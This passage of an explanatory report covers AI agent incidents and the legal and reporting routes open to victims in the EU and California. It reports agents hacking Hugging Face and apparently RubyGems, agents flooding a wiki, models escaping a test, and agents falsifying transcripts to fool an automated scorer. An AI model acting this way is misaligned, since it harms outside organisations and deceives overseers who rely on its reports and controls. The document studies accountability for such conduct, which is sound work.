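Safeguards against misuse can also hinder the people investigating it. Staff at Hugging Face first used leading models from commercial providers to analyse the intruder's log, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, including the intruder's commands and the code it had used to exploit flaws. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out.

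The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Agents using the model went through the whole log, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

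The attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the hacking test and run them without the classifiers that normally block high-risk requests. Hugging Face stressed that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it sent its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

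OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more help with security work. This suits a company that applies in advance, but not a small one that discovers an intruder over a weekend before it has applied. Providers also can't take urgent requesters at their word, because the espionage group that misused Claude Code claimed to be doing legitimate security work.

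### Commercial reasons to stay silent

A company that discloses what its agents did may alarm its customers and give regulators and opposing lawyers their best evidence. Even after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders had to press for the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the company promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing for cyber defence. The technical report came out about a month later. Some of that delay was reasonable, because early accounts of an intrusion are often wrong.

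The DSEwiki episode is a clearer example of silence. On 5 September 2026, one day after the outside researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

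OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developer's intentions, and that it had already shared similar cases. It had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. The Next Web considers this a real distinction, because only the Hugging Face case had security consequences for another company. But the distinction matters little to the owner of a website that agents have filled with messages. If a company that labels an episode "misalignment" publishes its findings only when it is ready, the owner may never hear from the company.

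### Reporting duties in Europe and California

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its own reporting law later that year.

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which enforces this part of the AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadline as "without undue delay" and specifies no number of days. It also notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so providers have one less reason not to report. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

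An incident counts as serious if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. It is therefore unclear whether the theft of 4,000 messages from one firm is large enough to count as a breach of data-protection rights.

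OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but not the wiki episode, to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It also did not file a report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" rather narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law covered the Hugging Face case but may not cover future ones.

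Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what has changed in response. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

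California's SB 53 has firmer deadlines but a narrower definition. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

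Under the definition that O'Melveny summarises, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused neither. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This might apply to the agents that falsified their transcripts, although the falsification seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

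Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but Sidley notes that the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but victims are not on that list. The yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymised.

### Hacking law when nobody meant to hack

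Computer-misuse law fits an operator who deliberately uses an agent to break into a system, since the agent is a tool like any other. It fits much less well when nobody intended the break-in. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, points out in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is knowingly hacking a website. The appeals court's ruling on Perplexity doesn't settle the matter, because Perplexity's assistant was carrying out a customer's request and the agents at Hugging Face were not.

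A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the grounds that OpenAI is responsible for their conduct (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. If the lawsuit succeeded, AI companies would have a stronger reason to prevent such intrusions, but victims would still need a way to find out whose agent was responsible.

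### How a victim can get an answer

The usual way to obtain account data is through the police. According to Anthropic's page on legal requests, law enforcement agencies and governments can request content and other account records, and can make emergency requests. A victim who chooses this route depends on the police to take up the case and get the right order.

American victims can also sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to the provider. Federal law on stored communications generally lets a company give a private party customer records, such as a name, but not the contents of messages. If that law covers AI providers, as Pfefferkorn argues, the victim could learn who held the account but not how the agent was instructed.

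Some providers contact victims voluntarily. OpenAI says it notifies the owners of other services on which its models used exposed credentials. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it can also report a software flaw to the software's maker and, in some circumstances, to national response teams or CISA. Such a report helps the maker fix the flaw but doesn't identify the customer whose agent exploited it.

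Some companies share reports about abusive accounts with each other. Microsoft's evidence led OpenAI to the account behind the SesameOp malware, and OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged tips about operators. These examples involve large companies with established security teams, so they are little evidence of how a provider would respond to a report from a small shop.

Child sexual abuse material has a more formal reporting channel. American law requires online services to report it to a central organisation, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. Services detect some of this material by matching the hashes of known files. Agent misuse would be harder to handle this way, because the mail service and the model provider would have different records of the same copied mailbox, and neither record is illegal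 in itself.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to answer outsiders. A company that hosts users' content must acknowledge a complaint about illegal content and tell the sender what it decided. Anthropic says the act covers certain features of its Claude.ai service. A complaint might therefore work against a fraudulent page a user published there, but probably not against a private agent session. The reply wouldn't have to name the user.

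| Route | Who must receive an answer or report | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Warrant or subpoena | The police or the party that obtained it | By the date in the order |
| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone who reports illegal hosted content and leaves contact details | Without undue delay |
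| Voluntary notice | Nobody | No legal deadline |

A victim usually needs a court order or the provider's cooperation to find out which account was behind an agent. Getting an order can take longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep unflagged API sessions, so the victim should first ask the provider to preserve the records.
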